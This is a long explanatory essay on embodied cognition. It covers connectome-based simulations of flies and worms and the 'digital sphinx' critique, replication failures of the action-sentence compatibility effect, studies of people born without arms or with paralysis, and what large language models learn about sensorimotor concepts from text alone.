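Flies have an advantage over rats because researchers have mapped the connections between nearly all the neurons in the fly's nervous system. Two groups have built detailed simulated fly bodies.

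Vaxenburg, Siwanowicz and colleagues (2025), in *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion*, took a female fly apart, imaged the pieces under a microscope and reassembled them in software as 67 segments, with feet that can stick to surfaces. The simulated fly learned to walk by imitating about 64 minutes of film, and to fly by imitating 43 seconds. The researchers then reused the flight controller and added simulated eyes to get it to fly over bumps and through a winding trench.

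Vaxenburg and colleagues do not mean the network as an exact model of the fly's nerve cord, and they warn against reading biological meaning into the signals it sends to the motors, as opposed to the torques that result. They also acknowledge that the films of flight show a larger species of fruit fly than the one they modelled. Simulating the air in full would have taken far too long, so they used an approximation and adjusted its coefficients until the simulated fly could hover. This is close to the tuning that Wang-Chen and Ramdya warn about, although the simulated fly could still stay in the air when the coefficients were off by 20%.

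The other body is from the NeuroMechFly series. In *NeuroMechFly v2*, Wang, Stimpfling and colleagues (2024) gave it vision, smell and feedback from its own movements. The simulated fly could track a plume of odour and walk over rough ground. It could also follow another fly, using a visual network whose connections came from a real fly's brain. The researchers could then see what the simulated visual neurons did during a chase.

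Researchers have been modelling the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, for longer. *OpenWorm*, a project that published an overview in 2018, joined a model of the worm's nerve cells to a body that moves through simulated fluid or gel. In 2024 Zhao and colleagues published a model worm with neural connections based on the connectome and muscles based on the worm's anatomy. It zigzagged towards an attractive target, as real worms do.

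A connectome leaves out much of what a simulation needs. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) explains that it gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not how strong or fast each synapse is, nor the electrical properties of the cells. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues filled the gaps in the simplest possible way and gave every neuron the same properties. Written in a simplified form, their model is

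τ dVᵢ/dt = −(Vᵢ − V₀) + c Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ sⱼ(t),

where Vᵢ is the voltage of neuron i, V₀ its resting value and Aᵢⱼ the number of synapses from neuron j, counted as negative if they are inhibitory. The term sⱼ stands for the spikes of neuron j, and a neuron spikes when its voltage reaches a threshold. The researchers fitted only the constant c, by trial and error. Even so, stimulating the simulated taste neurons that detect sugar set off activity linked to feeding. Here the wiring has to do nearly all the work, because there is almost nothing else to adjust.

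### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

In 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly, and released a video of a simulated brain controlling a fly's body. The company says it fed the output of a visual model into a simulation of the fly's brain and connected the simulation to the NeuroMechFly body. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the company also used trial-and-error learning to connect the pieces. It did not publish the details.

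Two weeks later, Brunton, Abe, Hu and Tuthill replied with a deliberately absurd model. In *The digital sphinx*, they put the connectome of a worm, which has no legs, into the body of a fly, and the fly walked realistically.

Signals from the fly's body enter the simulated worm neurons and spread along the worm's connections, which never change. A separate artificial network takes the activity of the worm's motor neurons as input and turns it into commands for the fly's legs. The physics program moves the legs, and new signals come back from the body. The training software, *MIMIC-MJX*, rewards the model for moving like a filmed fly and adjusts only the separate network until the model does.

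A small calculation shows how little the trained part needs from the worm. Suppose the worm neurons supply just two rhythmic signals, sin ωt and cos ωt. A leg that should swing with the same rhythm but start its cycle earlier by an angle φ needs the command

sin(ωt + φ) = cos φ · sin ωt + sin φ · cos ωt.

The trained network therefore only has to learn two weights per leg, cos φ and sin φ. Flies often walk by swinging three legs while the other three stand, so the two groups are half a cycle apart. The weights are 1 and 0 for the first group and −1 and 0 for the second. A pair of pendulums could supply the two signals just as well.

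With more signals, even the rhythm is unnecessary. If none of 300 signals is a weighted sum of the others over 300 moments, then any sequence of 300 commands exactly equals some weighted sum of the signals. Engineers use this fact in reservoir computing, where a fixed, often random network turns its input into many varied signals and only the weights used to combine them are trained. Brunton and colleagues say a random network could have replaced the worm's connectome in their model.

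In 2024, *Innate Orientating Behavior of a Multi-Legged Robot Driven by the Neural Circuits* had already described a legged robot that uses a simulated worm nervous system to find its way. This is fine as engineering, because nobody took the robot to be a model of a legged animal, but Eon's fly was meant to model a real fly. Srinivas Turaga, who helped build the fly body that learned to walk and fly, told The Transmitter that without published details no one could say whether Eon's model was any more accurate than a random network. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, conceded that it was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested calling it an embodied model.

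Grounding a brain model does not guarantee that it is accurate. The sphinx is grounded by Hoffmann and Pfeifer's standard, because it has to walk or fall over, yet it is wrong about every neuron in the fly. Giving a model a body can reveal that its nerve circuit is incomplete, but a flexible enough interface between the circuit and the body will hide the problem.

### What the reviewers objected to

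The three reviewers for the journal *eLife* agreed with the warning but not with all of the argument. In the most detailed review, the reviewer objected that Brunton and colleagues had claimed a random network would do as well without testing the claim. The reviewer asked them to shuffle the worm's connections, or to replace the worm with a random network or some other simple system. The reviewer also wanted them to extend the criticism to published academic models that use the same kind of learning, and to trained models with many adjustable numbers in general.

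Two reviewers doubted that the model was as meaningless as its makers thought. Worms crawl by bending rhythmically from side to side, and flies walk with the help of rhythm-generating circuits in the nerve cord, so training might have adapted a real rhythm from the worm to move legs. If so, the sphinx shows that a rhythm from almost any source is enough for walking. That result is interesting, but it is less informative about tasks that need something other than a rhythm. One reviewer expected it to be harder to make a worm's connectome steer by sight.

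The same reviewer asked perhaps the most useful question: if the researchers had put a fly's brain in the middle and connected the senses properly, could they have found out from the trained model whether it was meaningful? The sphinx's brain comes from the wrong animal, so everyone knows in advance that the model isn't meaningful. But with a real fly connectome and the same trained go-between, the walking might look identical.

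### A fly connectome that plays games

In September 2026 the Janelia Research Campus, with help from Google, released a connectome of a male fly's central nervous system, with about 166,700 neurons. It includes the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, which carries commands to the legs and wings and brings signals from the body back to the brain. Researchers can therefore simulate activity from the senses to the motor neurons without inventing the wiring in between.

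Within days, videos on social media showed the connectome playing the shooting game Doom and the rhythm game Beat Saber, working in Minecraft and controlling a robot. Mineault, a neuroscientist, looked for the code behind these demonstrations. Most of those whose code could be found did not run a full loop from sensation to movement.

The Beat Saber player had trained on a single song and could not play others, and its creator said that it made little use of what it saw. A memorised sequence of movements is enough for the game, because the blocks arrive on a fixed schedule whatever the player does. Other projects responded to their input, but they either trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome, as in the sphinx, or changed the strengths of its connections until the model played well. Mineault writes that "the connectome is beside the point" in those cases.

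Mineault welcomes the public's interest and thinks some real science may come of it, but says that getting a full loop to work with an intact connectome is still a research problem. Shiu's model of feeding did something very modest, but its success is better evidence about the wiring than a game of Doom is, because no trained player could account for the result.

### Telling a faithful model from a flexible one

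The most obvious test is to shuffle the wiring. Researchers keep the number of connections each neuron has, assign them to new partners at random, and retrain the go-between from scratch. If the shuffled fly learns to walk as quickly and as well as the original, the real wiring made no measurable difference to walking. Retraining is essential because the go-between would otherwise receive unfamiliar signals and even the sphinx would collapse, which would make the worm's wiring look important when it is not. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a natural candidate for this test, a controller whose structure is identical to an adult fly's connectome.

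If real and shuffled wiring performed equally well, that would not prove the model wrong, because the task might be too easy. The *eLife* reviewers made a related point when they asked for a measure of how complex the sphinx's walking was. A harder task would rely on a structure that random networks are unlikely to have. For example, flies have a ring of neurons that works as a compass, with a patch of activity that moves around the ring as the fly turns. A model that had to keep its heading in the dark would use that ring. But if the real wiring performed better, that would show only that it helps, and perhaps only that it makes a better reservoir.

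Researchers can also test a simulated fly by switching off particular neurons in its model brain, leaving the trained parts unchanged, and then switching off the same neurons in living flies. If silencing one cell type makes both the simulated and the real flies drag their hind legs, the trained parts that connect the model brain to the body are unlikely to explain the match. Such a result would answer doubts about the value of the model brain. The test only works on models whose neurons correspond to particular neurons in the animal.

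A network can predict the activity of a rat's motor cortex very well, yet the rat can perform a learned skill without that region. *Differential kinematic coding in sensorimotor striatum across behavioral domains reflects different contributions* compared how fast rats moved their limbs, heads and bodies before and after damage to the striatum.

One reviewer suggested a test that needs no animals, based on how many neurons the model uses. The trained sphinx uses many of the worm's neurons, while a biologically meaningful solution might use only a few. Using few neurons seems doubtful as a general rule for realism, because movement-related signals appeared almost everywhere in the brain-wide recordings from mice turning a wheel. A model that used few neurons might therefore be less lifelike.

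Neural recordings make a better test of a model if they played no part in building it. The virtual rodent partly met this standard. Its network learned only from movement, but the researchers then fitted a separate formula to each recorded neuron and tested it on other four-second stretches from the same neuron. A stricter test would fit the formulas on walking and rearing and use them to predict activity during grooming. With a connectome, researchers could skip the formulas and compare each simulated neuron directly with the real one.

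The strictest version of the test is to predict neural activity that nobody has yet recorded. The simulated zebrafish passed such a test when its makers examined living fish and found the neurons it had predicted. Neither the sphinx nor the Beat Saber player makes any testable prediction about a fly's neurons.

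## Thought and language when the body is missing or changed

The constitutive claim is that bodily activity is part of cognition, not just an influence on it. Its riskiest predictions are about people and can't be tested with simulated flies or rats. If understanding the word "throw" consists partly in preparing to throw, then someone who has never had hands should understand it less well, and someone who becomes paralysed should begin to lose that understanding. Even in healthy people, moving a hand should make it easier or harder to understand a sentence about hands.

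### Moving a hand to judge a sentence

In 2002 Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak asked people to decide whether sentences made sense. Some sentences described a movement towards the reader ("Art handed you the pen") and others a movement away ("You handed Art the pen"). Each person held down the middle of three buttons in a line leading away from the body. To answer yes, they let go and pressed the near button or the far one, depending on the condition. They let go sooner when the required movement matched the direction in the sentence.

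Glenberg and Kaschak proposed that people understand a sentence about an action by simulating the action in their own motor system, which would make a matching movement easier to start and a contrary one harder. In their first experiment, with 35 people, the effect was 155 milliseconds, or nearly 9% of the average response time of about 1,766 milliseconds. Pezzulo and colleagues cited it as evidence that even language may be grounded in action. Winter, Dudschig and colleagues call it a benchmark finding for embodiment in *The action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)* (2022).

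Other researchers had trouble replicating the effect. In 2015 Megan Papesh reported nine attempts, eight of which failed, including two that followed the original procedure closely. *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)* (Morey, Kaschak and colleagues, 2021) describes a much larger test in 18 laboratories. Glenberg and Kaschak both took part, so it is hard to dismiss the project as the work of hostile critics.

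The laboratories used a version of the task that Kaschak had helped develop in 2006. Participants heard the sentences through headphones while holding down a key on a keyboard turned sideways. A grey or black square on the screen showed them which of two other keys to press if the sentence made sense. If it was nonsense, such as "Art the pen handed you", they kept holding the first key. Each participant heard 40 sensible and 40 nonsensical sentences. Across participants, every sensible sentence appeared equally often with each combination of directions.

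The measure was the time from the start of the sentence until the participant let go, and the predicted effect was

effect = average time when the directions differ − average time when they match.

Before collecting any data, the researchers committed themselves to an interpretation. They would treat an effect below 50 milliseconds as negligible, and only one above 100 as consistent with the earlier literature. They recruited 1,492 people and kept 1,278 after excluding those who were left-handed, made too many errors or knew too little English. The 903 native speakers let go after these average times, in milliseconds:

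| | Hand moves towards body | Hand moves away |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence describes movement towards | 1,928 | 1,929 |
| Sentence describes movement away | 1,941 | 1,942 |

When the directions match, the average time is (1,928 + 1,942)/2 = 1,935 milliseconds. When they differ, it is (1,929 + 1,941)/2 = 1,935 milliseconds. The effect is zero to the nearest millisecond, and a statistical model that allowed for differences between people and between sentences estimated it to be within about half a percent of zero. In the 375 non-native speakers, the averages differed by 4 milliseconds in the opposite direction to the one predicted. No laboratory found a significant effect.

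People let go slightly sooner when a sentence described something coming towards them, regardless of which way they then had to move. This may be because approaching objects are important, but a simulation that prepares the hand to move in a particular direction should not produce this effect.

Morey and colleagues rightly interpret their result cautiously. They tested one version of the task, chosen partly because many laboratories could run it easily, and the result has no clear implications for brain recordings or for experiments with quite different methods. But each laboratory had planned to test at least 60 people, which matches or exceeds the usual number for such experiments. Other effects found in small samples now need the same kind of test before anyone bases a theory of language on them.

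### Is the motor activity part of understanding?

A reliable effect would not have established the constitutive claim either. When people read a word such as "kick", brain scans often show activity in areas that help control the leg. In 2008 Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza accepted such findings but argued that this activity might be a by-product. A person could understand the word in an abstract code, and activity could then spread to the motor areas linked to it. Similarly, Pavlov's dogs salivated when they heard a bell, but salivating was not part of hearing it. Mahon and Caramazza did think that connections to the senses and muscles enrich a concept, which would be impoverished without them but would still exist.

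Ostarek and Bottini (2021) explain in *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* that the same difficulty affects many experiments that compare matching and mismatching conditions. In one such experiment, people who have just read about an eagle in the sky recognise a picture of an eagle faster if its wings are outstretched than if they are folded. They may have formed a visual image while reading, but a purely abstract representation of the eagle's wings as open would also speed up recognition of the matching picture. In a later experiment, various kinds of visual interference that should have disrupted a visual image did not reliably reduce the advantage. This result supports the second explanation, or at least counts against the first.

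Friedemann Pulvermüller replies to the by-product argument that motor neurons are part of what a word activates, and that there is no separate, abstract meaning from which activity has to spread. He argues that because a child often hears "kick" while kicking or watching someone kick, the neurons for the word and those for the movement fire together, and their connections strengthen until they form a single assembly. In 2005 Pulvermüller and colleagues tested this by stimulating people's motor cortex with magnetic pulses. Pulses to the arm area led people to recognise arm words faster than leg words, and pulses to the leg area did the reverse. This is better evidence than a scan because the experimenters changed the brain activity. But a pulse also affects areas connected to its target, and a faster response doesn't show that comprehension would fail without the motor cortex.

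In Lawrence Barsalou's more flexible theory, people assemble a simulation to suit the situation, so the leg area need not become active every time someone reads "kick". This fits the uneven results well, but it may make the theory hard to test. Unless the theory specifies beforehand which situations call for a simulation, its supporters can explain almost any failed experiment by saying the situation didn't call for one.

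Ostarek and Bottini therefore recommend experiments that block a simulation and test whether understanding suffers. The results could show that simulation is necessary for understanding, that it helps when available, or that it does nothing. In a study of 198 people, a distracting hand task slowed judgements of whether words named living things, especially for words associated with more motor experience. In a similar study of 205 people, a visual task slowed judgements more for words associated with more visual experience. In another experiment, a flickering pattern made people worse at judging whether a table is round, but not whether it is furniture.

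These results are hard to explain if simulation plays no role, but they don't show that it is necessary, because the participants still understood the words. The evidence is also less consistent for movement than for vision. Tapping a hand or foot had no effect on how quickly people recognised verbs for hand or foot actions, and experiments on memory for such words and for graspable objects have produced conflicting results.

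### People born without arms

People born without arms offer a more drastic test than distraction, which lasts only a few seconds and probably never blocks a simulation completely. According to motor simulation theories, an observer recognises another person's movement by covertly imitating it. Someone who has never had arms should have little ability to imitate an arm movement, because the parts of the motor cortex that would normally control the arms serve neighbouring parts of the body.

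Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016), in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, report eight experiments with people born without arms or with severely shortened ones. These people perceived, predicted and understood arm actions as efficiently as other people. Like most people, they saw a moving arm as slightly further along its path than it was, but only if the position they anticipated would not be awkward for a real arm. Researchers had taken this bias for a sign of covert imitation.

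Vannuscorps and Caramazza added that there was "some variability", and the later dispute was largely over how to interpret it. In one experiment, participants watched an actor reduced to twelve points of light. Compared with people who had arms, three of the five participants recognised significantly fewer arm actions than leg actions. The other two did slightly better with arm actions. Vannuscorps and Caramazza emphasised those two, which makes sense if the question is whether simulation is necessary. One clear exception is enough to refute that claim, but exceptions can't show whether simulation normally helps. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* also argues from exceptions, using two people born with facial paralysis who recognise other people's expressions efficiently.

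Vannuscorps and Caramazza later changed their minds about the points of light. A new analysis showed that the two participants' advantage with arm actions was nothing special, since about 30% of people with arms would have a larger one. They tested three more people and published the combined results as *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (2023). The median scores, out of 20, were:

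| | Arm actions | Leg actions |
|---|---|---|
| Seven people born without typical arms | 10 | 18 |
| 27 people with typical limbs | 14 | 17 |

The eighth participant, who was also born without legs, did worse than the comparison group on both kinds of action. Unfamiliarity with the arm actions doesn't explain the difficulty, because the eight participants recognised nearly all of them when an actor mimed them in an ordinary film. In another test, they watched clips of mimed actions that started at a third of a second long and lengthened in steps. They needed a median of 4.3 steps to recognise an action, compared with 4.7 for people with arms.

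Vannuscorps and Caramazza now think that vision is enough to recognise a familiar action in good conditions, and that covert imitation helps when the view is poor. They compare covert imitation to lip-reading, which is useful in a noisy room but unnecessary in a quiet one. Imitation may also keep a movement in memory for a few seconds while the observer works out what it was. People born without arms have worse short-term memory for hand postures, which qualifies the 2016 claim that they memorise arm actions normally.

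The group was small and varied. Only three of the eight had no trace of either arm, and one had normally working hands attached just below the shoulders. That person could presumably imitate many hand postures, so their success is weaker evidence that the tests can be done without simulation. The three newest participants took the tests at home over a video link, whereas the comparison group had taken them on the experimenters' computer. The home setting might have lowered their scores, though it would not easily explain why performance suffered more on arm actions than on leg actions.

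Other tasks show clearer effects of a missing hand. Maimon-Mor, Schone and colleagues (2020), in *Motor control drives visual bodily judgements*, asked people whether pictures showed a left or a right hand. People born with one hand made more errors than people with two, and they differed from people who had lost a hand later. Having once had the hand therefore seems to matter more than having it now. But people born without a hand have also never seen it from their own point of view, so the experiment can't separate the effects of movement from those of vision.

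An enactivist can also object that people born without arms still act on the world, and many eat, write and use tools with their feet. When they watch a hand action, brain areas that control the feet and mouth become active, so they may understand the action through their own way of doing it. Vannuscorps and Caramazza reply that a person must already have recognised the action before their brain can select a different limb to do it with. This is plausible, but brain scans are too slow to show which comes first.

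Ostarek and Bottini point out that people without arms have watched other people's arms all their lives, so they may understand arm actions by simulating what those actions look like. Their success in understanding these actions counts against the need for *motor* simulation but leaves open whether some kind of simulation is necessary. To test that, researchers need to study how people who lack a particular sense understand a concept that can be experienced only through that sense.

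Colour is one such concept, and people blind from birth know a surprising amount about it. Some judge the similarities between colours much as sighted people do, and their judgments produce the familiar colour wheel. They know that lemons generally share a colour and cars don't. They are less reliable about the colours of animals, which sighted people rarely mention and which seldom matter to someone who can't see them. Brain scans of people comparing colours found that activity reflected the colours' similarities in part of the visual cortex in sighted people, and in a region associated with language in blind people.

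Ostarek and Bottini conclude that sensory and motor simulation is not strictly necessary for having concepts. This is a serious problem for the constitutive claim as Pezzulo and colleagues stated it, because they took it to imply that the bodily part is necessary. Defenders of the claim could answer that a blind person's concept of red is not the same as a sighted person's. That is surely partly right, since a blind person doesn't know what red looks like. But in that case sensory experience is part of *one way* of having the concept, and a person can think and talk about red without it.

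### Losing the ability to move

Dominey and colleagues drew a prediction from sensorimotor contingency theory about adults who have had normal bodies. If it is right, people with Parkinson's disease or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) should lose more than the ability to move.

Many studies seem to confirm this. People with Parkinson's disease often have more difficulty with action words than with other words, sometimes especially with words for the limbs the disease has affected most. Some have this difficulty without any general decline in thinking. Researchers have found similar problems in motor neuron disease, the group of illnesses that includes ALS.

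The evidence is weaker than it looks. Many of the studies compared verbs with nouns, which differ in grammar as well as in how closely they relate to action. A recent study of Parkinson's disease, whose plan a journal approved in advance, used carefully matched language and found no evidence of a special difficulty with action language.

Brain disease also confounds the test, because it rarely affects only the motor system. Around half of people with ALS have some change in thinking or behaviour, and about 15% develop frontotemporal dementia, which affects language, judgement and personality. If a patient can no longer walk and also struggles with verbs, the disease may have caused both problems separately. To support the forum's prediction, researchers would have to show that the loss of movement caused the difficulty with verbs.

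Vannuscorps and Caramazza describe a patient, J.R., whose brain was gradually wasting away in several regions that control movement, including the motor and premotor cortex. Over three years, J.R. found it increasingly hard to perform actions but continued to recognise other people's actions as quickly and accurately as healthy people. This is strong evidence that recognising an action does not require an intact motor system, although it comes from one person and concerns only recognition, not other kinds of thought.

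Locked-in syndrome also separates movement from thinking. It usually follows a stroke in the brainstem that cuts the pathways from the brain to the muscles. The person is awake but can typically move only their eyes and eyelids. Jean-Dominique Bauby, a French magazine editor with the syndrome, dictated a memoir by blinking his left eye. In 2008 Caroline Schnakers and colleagues adapted standard psychological tests so that locked-in patients could answer with their eyes. Patients with damage only in the brainstem had largely intact cognitive abilities, and clear deficits appeared only in patients with additional brain injuries.

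Some narrower abilities do seem to suffer. Also in 2008, Massimiliano Conson and colleagues asked locked-in patients to tell pictured left hands from right ones. Most people are slower when the pictured hand is in a position that would be hard for their own hand to adopt, but the patients did not show this effect. They may have lost some of their ability to imagine movements, as the forum would have predicted. Such a loss would be far more limited than a general loss of perception or thought.

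Bauby could still move an eyelid, but in 2022 Ujwal Chaudhary and colleagues described a man with ALS who had lost even reliable eye movements. Electrodes in his motor cortex let him raise or lower the pitch of a tone by changing his neural activity, and he used the tone to choose letters. At about one character a minute, he spelled out requests for particular foods and messages to his young son. An enactivist may find it significant that he needed a loop between his brain and the tone to communicate. But he must have had something to say before the loop existed, or he could not have learned to use it to communicate.

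Sensorimotor contingency theory needs to be more specific to explain these cases. A paralysed person, like someone sitting still, can keep the practical knowledge on which O'Regan and Noë base perception. If having this knowledge is enough, perceiving and thinking consist in knowledge once acquired by acting, not in acting itself. If the knowledge has to be in use, locked-in patients should be losing the ability to perceive and think, but those without other brain damage mostly aren't. The theory could still predict a slow decline over many years, but its defenders would have to specify the rate.

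The cases do not refute Pulvermüller's more limited claim about words. A brainstem stroke can leave the motor cortex intact, so hearing "kick" may still activate the neurons that once moved a locked-in person's leg.

### What text alone can teach

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn mainly by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text. They have never had a body, so researchers can use them to study how much of a human concept can be learned from language.

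Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared human ratings of about 4,442 words with ratings from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini. Seven of the scales measured qualities such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, without directly measuring bodily experience. Six measured how much people experience what the word refers to through a particular sense, and five measured how much they experience it by acting with a particular part of the body. The researchers then checked whether a model's ratings matched individual people's ratings less closely than people's ratings matched one another's.

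GPT-4 performed competitively on all seven of the non-bodily scales, four of the six sensory scales and two of the five motor scales. The other three models did so on some of the non-bodily scales and on none of the sensory or motor scales. GPT-4 had also learned from images, and its biggest improvements over GPT-3.5 were on scales related to vision. The images may explain this, but the two models differ in other ways. The models may have done poorly on movement because knowledge of it depends on having a body, or because people write less about how they move.

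All four models are now old. In newer experiments, larger models come closer to human ratings when asked directly about bodily experience. But when they produce words freely, they still don't draw on such information as people do.

In 2024 Giovanni Pezzulo, Thomas Parr, Paul Cisek, Andy Clark and Karl Friston argued that the important difference between animals and passive learners is how their knowledge arises. On their view, which builds on active inference, an animal learns by controlling what it senses and constantly tests its model of the world by intervening, while a passive learner only collects regularities. For example, someone who reads old weather records will find that storms tend to follow a falling barometer, but someone who pushes the needle down by hand will discover that this doesn't bring a storm.

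But language models learn from text written by people who have bodies and who recorded what happened when they intervened. Training text can include the fact that forcing a barometer's needle to move has no effect on the weather. Xu and colleagues mention the suggestion that language serves these models as a surrogate body, much as it gives blind people their knowledge of colour. Not all such models learn only passively, either, since developers now train many of them further by trial and error, for instance on programming tasks where the model runs its code and receives the result.

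The dependence on human records limits what either side can conclude. A model's success shows that a learner without a body can acquire a good deal of conceptual knowledge second-hand, but not that the knowledge could have arisen without bodies. The models' failures don't show that a body is the only remedy, and GPT-4's results on vision suggest that there may be others. The models also need far more language than a child does. GPT-3 learned from an amount of text that would take a person about 20,000 years to read, so a body may make learning much quicker even where it isn't necessary.
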